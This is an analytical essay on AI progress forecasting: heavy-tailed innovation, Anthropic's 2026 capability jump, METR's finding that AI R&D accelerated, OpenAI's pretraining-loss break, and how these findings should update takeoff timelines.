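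The patent data weaken this test because the value of patents is far more unequal than their citations. Two fields with the same citation curve could therefore differ greatly in the value of their best ideas. Hanson conceded that citations might reflect only the rank of an advance within its field, though he thought this unlikely. Citations also don't cover methods that companies keep secret. Hanson's argument is evidence that AI research is no lumpier than other research, but the financial returns on other research have a very heavy tail, so the argument doesn't show that AI progress is thin-tailed.

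### A few algorithms, spread over years

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had cut the computing needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines which innovations were responsible. The researchers trained small models, removed or replaced one component at a time, and measured how much more computing each model then needed.

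Most components made less than a twofold difference. The exception was the change from LSTMs, which read text one word at a time, to Transformers, which compare the words of a passage directly. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the innovations together gave a factor of 3,360:

| Innovation | Factor | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7 | 16% |
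| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |

Improvement factors multiply, so it is natural to divide credit among innovations using logarithms. By this measure, AI's algorithmic progress was extremely concentrated. Some of that concentration comes from counting the Transformer as one innovation, although it combined several ideas that researchers had already used separately.

The Transformer's efficiency advantage over LSTMs grew with scale. It was about eightfold at the smallest scale Gundlach and colleagues compared, about 77-fold at the scale of 2017, and several hundredfold at that of 2023. The advantage grew over time because companies trained larger models, with the compute used to train notable models rising about fourfold a year. A single extreme innovation can therefore produce years of smooth progress rather than a jump. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline,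 because the same series of modern models gains about 63% a year in efficiency against LSTMs and nothing against ordinary Transformers.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude below the largest scale in the extrapolation, or about six for those with LSTMs. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two scaling exponents by 25%, while holding the small-scale results fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two largest innovations still accounted for most of the total. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests a third candidate, the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of a model for each word. Gundlach and colleagues credit it with a constant factor of 2, but other studies estimate 7 or 20 at large scale.

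They did not test improvements in training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on each combination of seven model recipes and seven collections of text from 2019 to 2025. Better text cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two results are compatible because the period Patel and Han studied begins after the arrival of the Transformer. One rare, very large innovation could have been followed by years in which most progress came from better filtering of text and many small changes. Neither study covers the training of reasoning models, which may have been another large innovation.

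The case for a heavy tail in single innovations is therefore fairly strong. The data on patents and drugs support it and cover hundreds of cases or more. The few AI algorithms that researchers have measured also fit the pattern, but there are far too few of them to estimate the tail's exponent.

### What the AI record can show

Even if innovations are heavy-tailed, benchmark scores need not be. Ho and colleagues model scores with an S-shaped curve of steepness s, on which a model's score rises from 12% to 88% as its capability passes through a range of 4/s around the benchmark's difficulty. Frontier capability rises 0.55 units a year on their scale, so this takes more than three and a half years if s is 2 and eleven months if s is 8. On a steep benchmark with few model releases, steady progress can look like a sudden jump from failure to success. Large jumps on single benchmarks are therefore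 common, but they are only moderate evidence that anything other than the scores is heavy-tailed.

An index averages many such benchmarks. Suppose their jumps, in units of capability, are independent and follow a power law with exponent α. By the single-big-jump principle, a large jump in the average of n benchmarks usually comes from one of them, and

P(average > x) ≈ n^(1−α) × P(single benchmark > x)

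With 40 independent benchmarks and α = 2, a jump of a given size is 40 times rarer in the index than in any one benchmark, though the exponent stays the same. If a new model improves on all the benchmarks together, the index jumps as often as each benchmark does. Large jumps in overall capability therefore require a cause that affects nearly every task, such as a much larger model or a new way of training.

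Developers also share such causes because they buy the same chips and copy each other's methods, so thirty releases from five companies may contain far fewer than thirty independent jumps. Even if every release were independent, treating the top tenth as exceedances would yield only one a year at ten frontier releases a year. Collecting the twenty that Belzile and Davison recommend would then take two decades.

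Release timing can also create apparent jumps. Suppose a company progresses steadily and usually tests a finished model for eight months before releasing it. If it releases one model after only a month of testing, that model will appear seven months ahead of the trend, even though the company's research has not sped up. Giving a few customers early access to a model can have the same effect if analysts count that as the release date. A company can also make steady progress look like a jump by releasing its small models first and holding back the largest.

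Suppose none of these problems existed and releases above the trend line beat it by two months on average. The table compares an exponential distribution with a generalized Pareto distribution that has the same mean and α = 3. The last column is the likelihood ratio for a jump of exactly the stated size.

| Jump above trend | Chance of at least this, thin tail | Chance of at least this, power law | Likelihood ratio for the power law |
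|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3% | 5% | 0.9 |
| 12 months | 0.25% | 1.6% | 2.4 |
| 24 months | 0.0006% | 0.3% | 100 |

If the tail is thin, thirty releases above the line have about a 60% chance of including at least one jump of seven months. A jump that size is slightly more likely under the thin tail than under the power law, so a forecaster who gave the two distributions equal weight would lower the probability of the power law from 50% to 47%. The trend breaks that analysts reported between 2024 and 2026 don't help much in distinguishing the two either, because a lasting change of pace is weak evidence about the size of single jumps.

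The cases for and against a heavy tail in overall capability, measured in months or index points, are both weak. A forecaster still has to choose how much weight to give the power law, and the estimated chance of a rare large jump depends almost entirely on that choice. With a weight of one half, the chance that the next release above the line beats it by two years or more is about 1 in 700. The chance falls to about 1 in 3,400 with a weight of one tenth, and to 1 in 160,000 with a weight of zero.

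## Were the AI jumps of 2026 single steps or a faster pace?

A jump of a few months is weak evidence about how heavy the tail is, but it may be a sign that the pace of progress has changed. For most of 2026, people argued about whether the pace had changed. At first they had only one model's score as evidence, and later they had unreleased models and the training records of two companies.

### Five months ahead of the line

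Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. On the AECI, Anthropic's internal index, it scored 5.8 points above a line through the company's eight earlier frontier models. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead. (The seven months mentioned earlier was its lead on cybersecurity tests.)

Anthropic also estimated how much progress had sped up. The estimate was 1.86 times if the faster phase began with Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, and 4.28 times if it began with Opus 4.6, in February. Most of this difference is arithmetic. If a model is Δ points above an old line of slope b, and the analyst puts the break t years before its release, the new slope divided by the old one is about

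1 + Δ/(b × t)

With a gap of 5.8 points and a slope of 13.6, this gives 2.1 for a break four and a half months before the release and 3.6 for a break two months before. A break one week before would give 23. Anthropic's own figures differ somewhat because it used a slightly steeper old line. The estimate for the two-month break depends on only two frontier models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so it mostly restates the jump as a speed.

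Nine days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 1.0 point above the old line, within the usual error. If all of Anthropic's models had been improving 4.28 times as fast since February, Opus 4.7 should have scored about 8.5 points above it. If releases typically miss the line by 3 points, as in the earlier example, the actual score is about 20 times as likely under the old pace as under the 4.28-fold one. It is only twice as likely under the old pace as under a 1.86-fold pace since November, because that pace would have put the model just 4.6 points above the line.

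Opus 4.7 was also a smaller model, and it was released too soon after Mythos Preview to have benefited much from that model's help. If Mythos Preview was ahead because of its size, Opus-class models should have stayed near the old trend line while larger models stayed above it. So the result fitted a single step well, but it was weak evidence against a moderate acceleration.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd considered four explanations for the jump that spring. It could have been a fluke, or Anthropic could have trained the model with an unusually large amount of computing power. AI models could have been learning general skills that would make progress on long tasks speed up by itself. Or AI could have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that the company was advancing three times as fast. Todd thought a fluke or a large training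 run most plausible, and called the model "just a single data point".

Mythos Preview cost customers about five times as much as Opus, which is some direct evidence for the large training run. Suppose that training compute normally grows fourfold a year and accounts for half of the 13.6 points. A model trained with five times the compute of one from two months earlier would then gain nearly 7 points more than it would from normal growth, enough to explain the whole gap.

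The evidence that AI had made researchers much faster was weaker. In an informal survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls that very unlikely, and Todd cites an estimate of 1.6 times by Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt. Todd estimated that a gain of 1.6 times would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times. The researchers who built Mythos Preview also did much of the work with earlier, weaker models, so the help it gave them could not explain its own score.

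The outside estimates that put the model roughly on the trend of Epoch AI's public index were converted from Anthropic's own scores, as a commenter told Todd. They could show that Anthropic had caught up with the industry's frontier. They also looked like a reason to doubt the jump, but they did not independently check the size of Anthropic's gain.

Todd was right to leave the question open given this evidence. The evidence gave some support to a forecaster who expected the pace to double because of the jump, but no more than to one who expected a single step. Extending the 4.28-fold line to the end of the year was already a mistake at the time, because Opus 4.7 did not fit it.

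### What the unreleased models added

From August to October 2026, a small team from METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani (2026), reports the main result. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

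In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger thezvi of the first section, reports that the AECI had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, compared with an estimate of about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. METR's range for the overall speedup was about 1.3 to 3. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone fit a single step at Mythos Preview with no change of pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

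METR's faster line rises about 29 points a year, so the older one rose about 15. If the pace changed in October 2025, frontier models should have been about 7 points above the old line in April 2026 and about 14 points above it in October. If there was a single step in April, they should have been about 6 points above it in both months. The two explanations were almost impossible to tell apart when Mythos Preview came out in April, but their predictions for October differed by 8 points. With a scatter of 3 points, one model exactly on the faster line in October would favour the change of pace over the single step by about 35 to 1.

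Release timing may exaggerate the change a little, because an unreleased model may appear on the graph at the date it was finished. But at the old pace, a three-month head start adds just under 4 points, and an 8-point difference would take more than six months.

A step and a faster pace could also have happened together. The LessWrong user dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) tried several fits to METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview plus a moderately steeper line fitted it quite well.

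| Data and method | Pace after the break, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, break at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| Anthropic, break at Opus 4.6 | 4.28 |
| METR, unreleased models included, break in October 2025 | 1.9 |
| METR, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos Preview and a new slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay, the same with the new slope ten weeks later | 1.69 |

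METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 and the figure of 1.4 both come from Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Every estimate in the table is above 1, but all use overlapping data, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among seven separate studies would be. dprkay also warns that the error bars are very large, and that an index may tend to form straight lines because people keep building new benchmarks to suit the current models.

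METR acknowledged that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths Naam derives from benchmark scores are 33 times those OpenAI reported from its internal work and 41 times Google's. These ratios reflect the level of capability more than the pace of improvement, although Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. Anthropic has published no comparable data, so Naam's figures can't show whether Anthropic's models were improving faster at messy work.

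### What caused it, and what Anthropic withheld

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. This weakens the best argument for a pure step, but it also makes it harder to explain why Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7. dprkay reasons that if Mythos Preview had only the usual amount of compute for its date, Anthropic must have trained Opus 4.7 with considerably less than usual.

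By METR's tentative estimate, help from AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Cotra, who neither took part in METR's assessment nor saw the unredacted version, works out what this would require. The calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), by Cotra, starts from the fact that better methods are only one source of progress, the other being more compute. Suppose better methods normally supply a share s of progress. To double total progress without buying compute any faster, a company has to find better methods

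1 + 1/s

times as fast, which is three times if s is one half. If researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so that labour must become nine times as productive. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9, then raises it to about 10 because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

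Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about 12 times from the newest internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated figure. But in the spring they had reported an average gain of 4 times when an informed outsider estimated 1.6, so self-reports are a poor check on the calculation. The calculation is more useful for showing how much AI must help before overall progress doubles. Accepting the 80% figure means accepting a very large change in how research is done.

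METR's most direct evidence about the cause isn't public. Anthropic had the right to redact anything confidential and removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and list what was missing. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and its own staff disagreed to some extent. One Anthropic researcher quoted in the report favoured an explanation other than AI, but that explanation is redacted. Two of the eleven researchers quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor.

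Readers therefore have to treat METR's view of the cause partly as testimony, but there are two reasons to give it weight. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the data must have changed their minds. METR also saw figures the public did not. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speedup from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

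Mowshowitz argues that anyone who made a major update after METR's report must have made a mistake earlier. That is fair to people who had read the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, which put the speedup at 1.5 times or more six weeks before the report, but it is too harsh on someone forecasting in the spring. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. That estimate was defensible when the public scores were consistent with a single step and nobody outside the company could see the models that would later contradict it.

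### A speedup that OpenAI had already had

The strongest rival to METR's account accepts the faster pace but disputes the cause. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress at the industry's frontier had already sped up about twofold in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Looking at each developer separately, nostalgebraist finds that almost all of this speedup came from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress showed no such break until late 2025, when it also sped up about twofold, with a roughly straight trend line before and after.

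On this reading, each company sped up once, when it got large-scale reinforcement learning to work, and Anthropic did so later than OpenAI. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems and learns from which attempts succeed. Nobody had credited the 2024 break to help from AI, because the coding tools of the time were too weak, so nostalgebraist asks why the later break should need a different explanation. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before their respective breaks, so it was also faster afterwards and caught up.

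This account explains why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers. OpenAI's models had steepened the industry's trend before October 2025, so a twofold speedup at Anthropic would change the combined trend by less. But the estimate would also have fallen if AI had sped up Anthropic alone, so the figure does little to distinguish between the explanations.

The delay is harder to explain. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before METR's break. The company may have needed that long to scale up this kind of training, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

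METR's division of the causes partly agrees with nostalgebraist's view, since it gives AI the smaller role in late 2025 and the larger one a year later. This leaves open why the faster pace lasted. METR attributes most of that persistence to AI, but OpenAI's faster pace after 2024 also lasted, at a time when AI could give researchers little help. Both accounts predict a straight, steeper line for Anthropic's first year after the break. They differ more about later progress, because growing help from AI should make the line steeper still.

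They also differ about OpenAI, which uses AI heavily in its own research. The LessWrong user Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that if AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should have seen a large speedup too. OpenAI's published figures show its researchers' use of coding tools rising by about 900% from July, with a similar trend in lines of code per contributor, but experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. This is moderate evidence against METR's explanation, since experiments are closer to research results than lines of code are. However, researchers might be running better experiments instead of more.

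### How well is the 2024 break established?

nostalgebraist's argument takes the 2024 break for granted. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on its index rose 90% faster from April 2024, and that METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October of that year. With more than a year of releases after the break, analysts could test it far better than anyone could test the jump in April 2026.

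The comparison of reasoning models with earlier ones, described in the first section, was such a test. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures of capability. One was a straight line, and another allowed a single bend at whatever date fitted best. A third used separate lines for reasoning and other models, so it could include both a jump and a change of slope. The remaining five steepened gradually. The most extreme of them was the hyperbola

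y = a + b/(t₀ − t)

which goes to infinity at the date t₀.

Epoch AI tested each curve on scores that had not been used to fit it, because choosing the curve closest to past scores would have favoured the more flexible curves. It fitted each curve to the early scores, measured the curve's errors over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated this until the data ran out. It chose the six-month window in advance.

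They also prepared the data in four ways. One fills in a value for every day between releases, because otherwise a burst of releases can look like faster progress. They then dropped observations, one at a time or in blocks, to see whether the winning curve changed.

On the three measures that showed an acceleration, several of the gradually steepening curves predicted almost as well as the separate lines. The data therefore support an acceleration much better than they support any particular shape for it. The shape matters for forecasts because a straight line and a hyperbola that match over the past two years can diverge widely over the next two.

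The separate lines also had an unfair advantage, because Epoch AI knew in 2026 that reasoning models had mattered. A forecaster at the start of the test period, in mid-2024, could not have sorted models into those two groups, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model only that September. The winning model can't predict when another such break will occur. The comparison was the best available evidence that a developer's pace can change permanently, but Epoch AI published it on the day Anthropic released Opus 4.7, so it could not show whether the pace had just changed again.

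### OpenAI's training loss

The most dramatic trend break of the year appeared in a different measure. Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a very large amount of text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage:

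loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Here p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and the sum covers all N tokens of a test text. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Loss is useful for comparing models released years apart because the test text can stay the same.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on part of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight segments to these losses, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, other ways of fitting the trend gave speedups of between four and ten times. In the two-segment fit,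 the loss fell by 0.12 in about nine months of 2026, compared with 0.07 in the previous three and a quarter years.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a more ordinary explanation. For about two years OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining. Around March 2026 it finished a model known internally as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI then had both a backlog of better methods and enough chips for several larger training runs. The next important model followed five or six months later, and since the largest runs usually take three or four months, there was time for it. gw doesn't say that this must be what happened, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and faults METR for leaving it out.

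A rough calculation shows that a backlog could produce a break of this size. Over the four years, the loss fell by about 0.19, or 0.047 a year. If OpenAI's research had advanced steadily at this rate, but two years of results had reached its models only in 2026, the loss would have fallen by about 0.06 before the break and 0.13 after it, close to the actual 0.07 and 0.12. The 2026 rate is about seven times the rate before the break but only about 3.3 times the four-year average, so part of the apparent acceleration comes from the slowness of the earlier years.

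The calculation uses a rate chosen to match the total, so it can't prove that there was a backlog. But if gw is right, a fit with a sharp break in February 2026 is roughly what we should have expected. Cotra and Denain were justified in reporting a striking change in the data, but readers should not have concluded that research had sped up sevenfold, because the history that gw describes was already public.

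The backlog would also make the fast fall in loss temporary. In the time-series terms used earlier, the fall would be a step spread over several releases. Once OpenAI has used up the backlog, its loss should fall by about 0.02 over six months, compared with 0.08 if the new pace lasts.

On 4 December Anthropic published its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also discusses the measure's advantages and drawbacks. METR concluded that Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, possibly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This difference fits the backlog explanation, since only OpenAI had the two lost years. However, the companies measured their losses on different texts, so the sizes of the two declines can't be compared directly. Anthropic's acceleration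 still needs an explanation, and METR's account of help from AI may provide one.

### Why the indices show no such break

Neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index, a combined measure, had a break in early 2026. If OpenAI's models suddenly became so much better at prediction, their scores on these general indices should arguably have jumped too.

Models with about the same loss can differ in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That gap is larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and much of it came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not capture. Kaplan gives this omission as one of the measure's main drawbacks.

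Three METR researchers proposed a fuller explanation in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. A model can improve by predicting text better or by using many output tokens effectively, for example to work through a problem before answering. The indices let models do the latter, but pretraining loss doesn't measure it. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in their use of tokens in one period and mainly in prediction in another. The trend in loss would then bend sharply while the indices stayed nearly straight.

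For example, suppose a company's index score rises by 15 points a year, with 13 points from better use of tokens and 2 from better prediction. If prediction then improves seven times as fast and adds 14 points a year, while better use of tokens adds only 1, the score still rises by 15 points a year, even though the loss shows a sevenfold acceleration.

The explanation requires one source of progress to slow down at about the time the other speeds up, which would be a coincidence if the two were unrelated. But a company has limited chips and researchers, so moving them from one stage of training to the other would naturally cause some of this pattern. OpenAI's progress from 2024 to 2025, when its models' loss hardly fell but their scores rose quickly, fits the first half of the explanation. The evidence for the second half is weaker because it covers less than a year. METR describes such notes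 as unfinished work with less review than its reports, and the three researchers offer theirs only as a possible explanation.

A simpler possibility is that lower loss on OpenAI's code has little effect on the tasks in the indices, or affects them only after further training. In either case, the lack of a break in the indices is a good reason not to read the sevenfold figure as a sevenfold rise in capability. This lack is weaker evidence against an acceleration at Anthropic, because METR dates that acceleration to October 2025, four months before the break in OpenAI's loss, and found it mainly in one company's models.

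## How far should those jumps move beliefs about takeoff?

Takeoff is the course and speed of AI progress from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. To get from that estimate to a date for takeoff, a forecaster first needs one or more models of how takeoff works, and then has to estimate how probable that speedup was under each.

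### Four kinds of takeoff model

The simplest models extend the existing trend. In these models, chips, training runs and methods improve at a roughly constant rate, and AI becomes more useful each year without affecting that rate much. Ryan Greenblatt held this view of the near future in August 2025, expecting METR's time horizon to keep doubling about every 170 days for the next two years. Such forecasts have recently been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes this about Todd's own March 2025 projections of where existing trends would lead by the end of 2026.

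Models of gradual acceleration add a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI sooner. Tom Davidson modeled this loop in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). He measured takeoff from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that crossing this gap requires 10,000 times more effective compute, which is the computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. That would take 5.7 years if effective compute grew fivefold a year, or two years if it grew a hundredfold a year, which Davidson thought possible.

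People who hold this view expect to see the acceleration coming. Davidson estimates that AI able to do the first 20% of tasks already makes AI research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. But a gradual takeoff can still be quick, and Davidson gave a 25% chance that it would last less than a year. Paul Christiano, a well-known defender of the gradual view, had even shorter expectations by November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as giving a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year.

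Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known proponent of a late, abrupt jump. He expects an AI system to cross some threshold, perhaps because of one missing idea, after which its abilities rise much faster than any earlier trend. A common argument for this view is that human brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, which can do almost none of our work. The years before the jump may look ordinary, so trends would give little warning. Christiano disagrees, and the two later made a bet over it. Davidson draws a different conclusion from the brain comparison. If tripling a model's size is enough for a similar gain, training the larger model takes about ten times the compute. With compute growing fivefold a year, that increase takes less than a year and a half without any jump.

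Bottleneck models also include the feedback loop, but they assume that something else limits it. AI researchers need data from the outside world and chips to run experiments, and AI can't produce more of either just by thinking faster. If 30% of a research project's time is spent waiting for experiments, research would become only 3.3 times as fast (1/0.3) even if AI did everything else instantly. These models therefore allow for a speedup before takeoff but predict that it will level off. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, holds this kind of view. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls arguing for a year and a half that AI's missing learning abilities limited its usefulness, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

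The doubled pace counts most against the steady trend. Gradual acceleration and bottleneck models both allow a speedup of that size at some point. Models with an abrupt jump imply so little about the years before the jump that the doubled pace hardly tests them.

### The AI Futures Project's November update

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The group's forecasts have moved several times since. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) reports that improvements to the group's model, mainly in how it treats the automation of research, shifted the median date for fully automated coding by three to five years. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65%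 of the scenario's pace. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed the dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt "somewhat more confident" in them.

METR's report came out less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted it to mean that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. (AI's share was 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, and 2^0.8 is about 1.7.) Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November.

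All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

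One of their methods was to filter the existing model. The model contains many uncertain quantities, such as how good AI is at choosing experiments. Each simulation draws a value for every quantity and calculates a path of future progress. Lifland and colleagues kept only the paths that matched the 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 and read the new dates from those. They compared the result with several simpler extrapolations:

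| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered model | February 2027 |
| AI's skill at choosing experiments, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extra research speed per ECI point, extrapolated | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation, extrapolated | Late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of their speedup, extrapolated | Mid-2028 |

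When they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the filtered model gave later dates, because the remaining paths grew more slowly.

The straight-line method assumes no further acceleration, so much of the move to 2027 requires only that the recent pace continues. The methods draw on much of the same information about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The filtered model gives the earliest date, February 2027, partly because in its median path AI already chose experiments as well as a median human researcher in September 2026. If AI was not that good by then, the February date is too early.

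Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors in the modelling. They also looked for reasons the August model had been wrong, such as bad parameter values or structural faults, but reached no strong conclusion.

### Filtering the model or doubting it

Filtering is a valid way to apply Bayes' rule if the model is right. But fewer than 4% of the simulated paths had a speedup that large, and those paths require unusual values for some of the model's quantities. The tails of the starting distributions determine how common such values are, and forecasters set those distributions largely by judgement. A model can be badly wrong in its tail even when it looks reasonable in its ordinary range, as with the Venezuelan rainfall.

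The tails also determine how the surprise is divided between its possible causes. Suppose the speedup is 5 units larger than expected on some scale. AI may help researchers more than expected at every level of capability, which raises the pace once, or capability may be growing faster, which keeps bringing later dates forward. If both uncertainties are normal, with a spread of 1 for the help and 2 for the growth, then in the remaining paths an average of 1 unit comes from extra help and 4 from faster growth, in proportion to the squares of the spreads. With the spreads exchanged, 4 units of the same speedup come from extra help and 1 from faster growth, and the forecast for later years is quite different.

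Filtering can't show that a different model would have done better, because the simulation doesn't contain one. Suppose a forecaster gave 90% to the main model and 10% to a rival that had put the chance of this speedup at 40%. The rival's probability rises to

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.04) ≈ 0.53

The forecaster should now give the rival model slightly more than half the weight in the forecast. If the filtered main model gives a 90% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 and the rival gives 30%, the combined chance is 58%. The rival could instead predict a faster takeoff than the main model, since the main model's failure doesn't show whether its later dates are too early or too late. But the forecaster must have specified the rival before seeing the result, because anyone can build a model afterwards that would have made a known speedup likely.

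The 1.7-fold speedup is an uncertain estimate, but this calculation treats it as a fact. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If AI's share is still 80%, dprkay's figure of 1.63 from a steeper line would imply a speedup from AI of only 1.5. METR's estimate of 1.4 for several developers together would imply 1.3.

To allow for this, suppose that the true speedup from AI was either about 1.7 or about 1.25. The main model gave the larger value a 4% chance and the rival gave it 40%, so with weights of 90% and 10% its chance before the report was 7.6%. The update depends on how much more likely METR was to report 1.7 if that was the true value:

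| Likelihood ratio of the report | Chance that the 1.7-fold speedup is real | Probability of the rival model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 13% |
| 5 | 29% | 20% |
| 20 | 62% | 35% |
| No error possible | 100% | 53% |

If METR's range is a 90% interval and the estimate for AI's share has a similar proportional error, the ratio is about 2. That is probably too low, given the confidential evidence METR's team saw, but the ratio must exceed 12 for the larger speedup to be more likely than not. A forecaster who fully believed the August model should therefore have suspected an error in METR's estimate before accepting it. Lifland and colleagues mostly accepted it, which makes sense if they had limited confidence in the model. Limited confidence was reasonable, because earlier modelling changes had moved the model's dates so far.

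### Shorter timelines and an intelligence explosion

A superhuman AI researcher could arrive soon without an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. Davidson divides the feedback loop into stages:

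higher capability → more research labour → more total research effort → higher capability

The loop can be written as a product. Suppose 1% more capability, measured as effective compute, provides a% more research labour, 1% more labour adds b% to total effort, and 1% more effort eventually adds c% to capability after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. With a fixed supply of chips, progress accelerates if

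a × b × c > 1

With a = 2, b = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the product is 0.8, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last. If a is 3, the product is 1.2 and each round is larger. But if researchers then run short of chips for experiments and b falls to 0.3, the product drops to 0.72 and the rounds shrink again.

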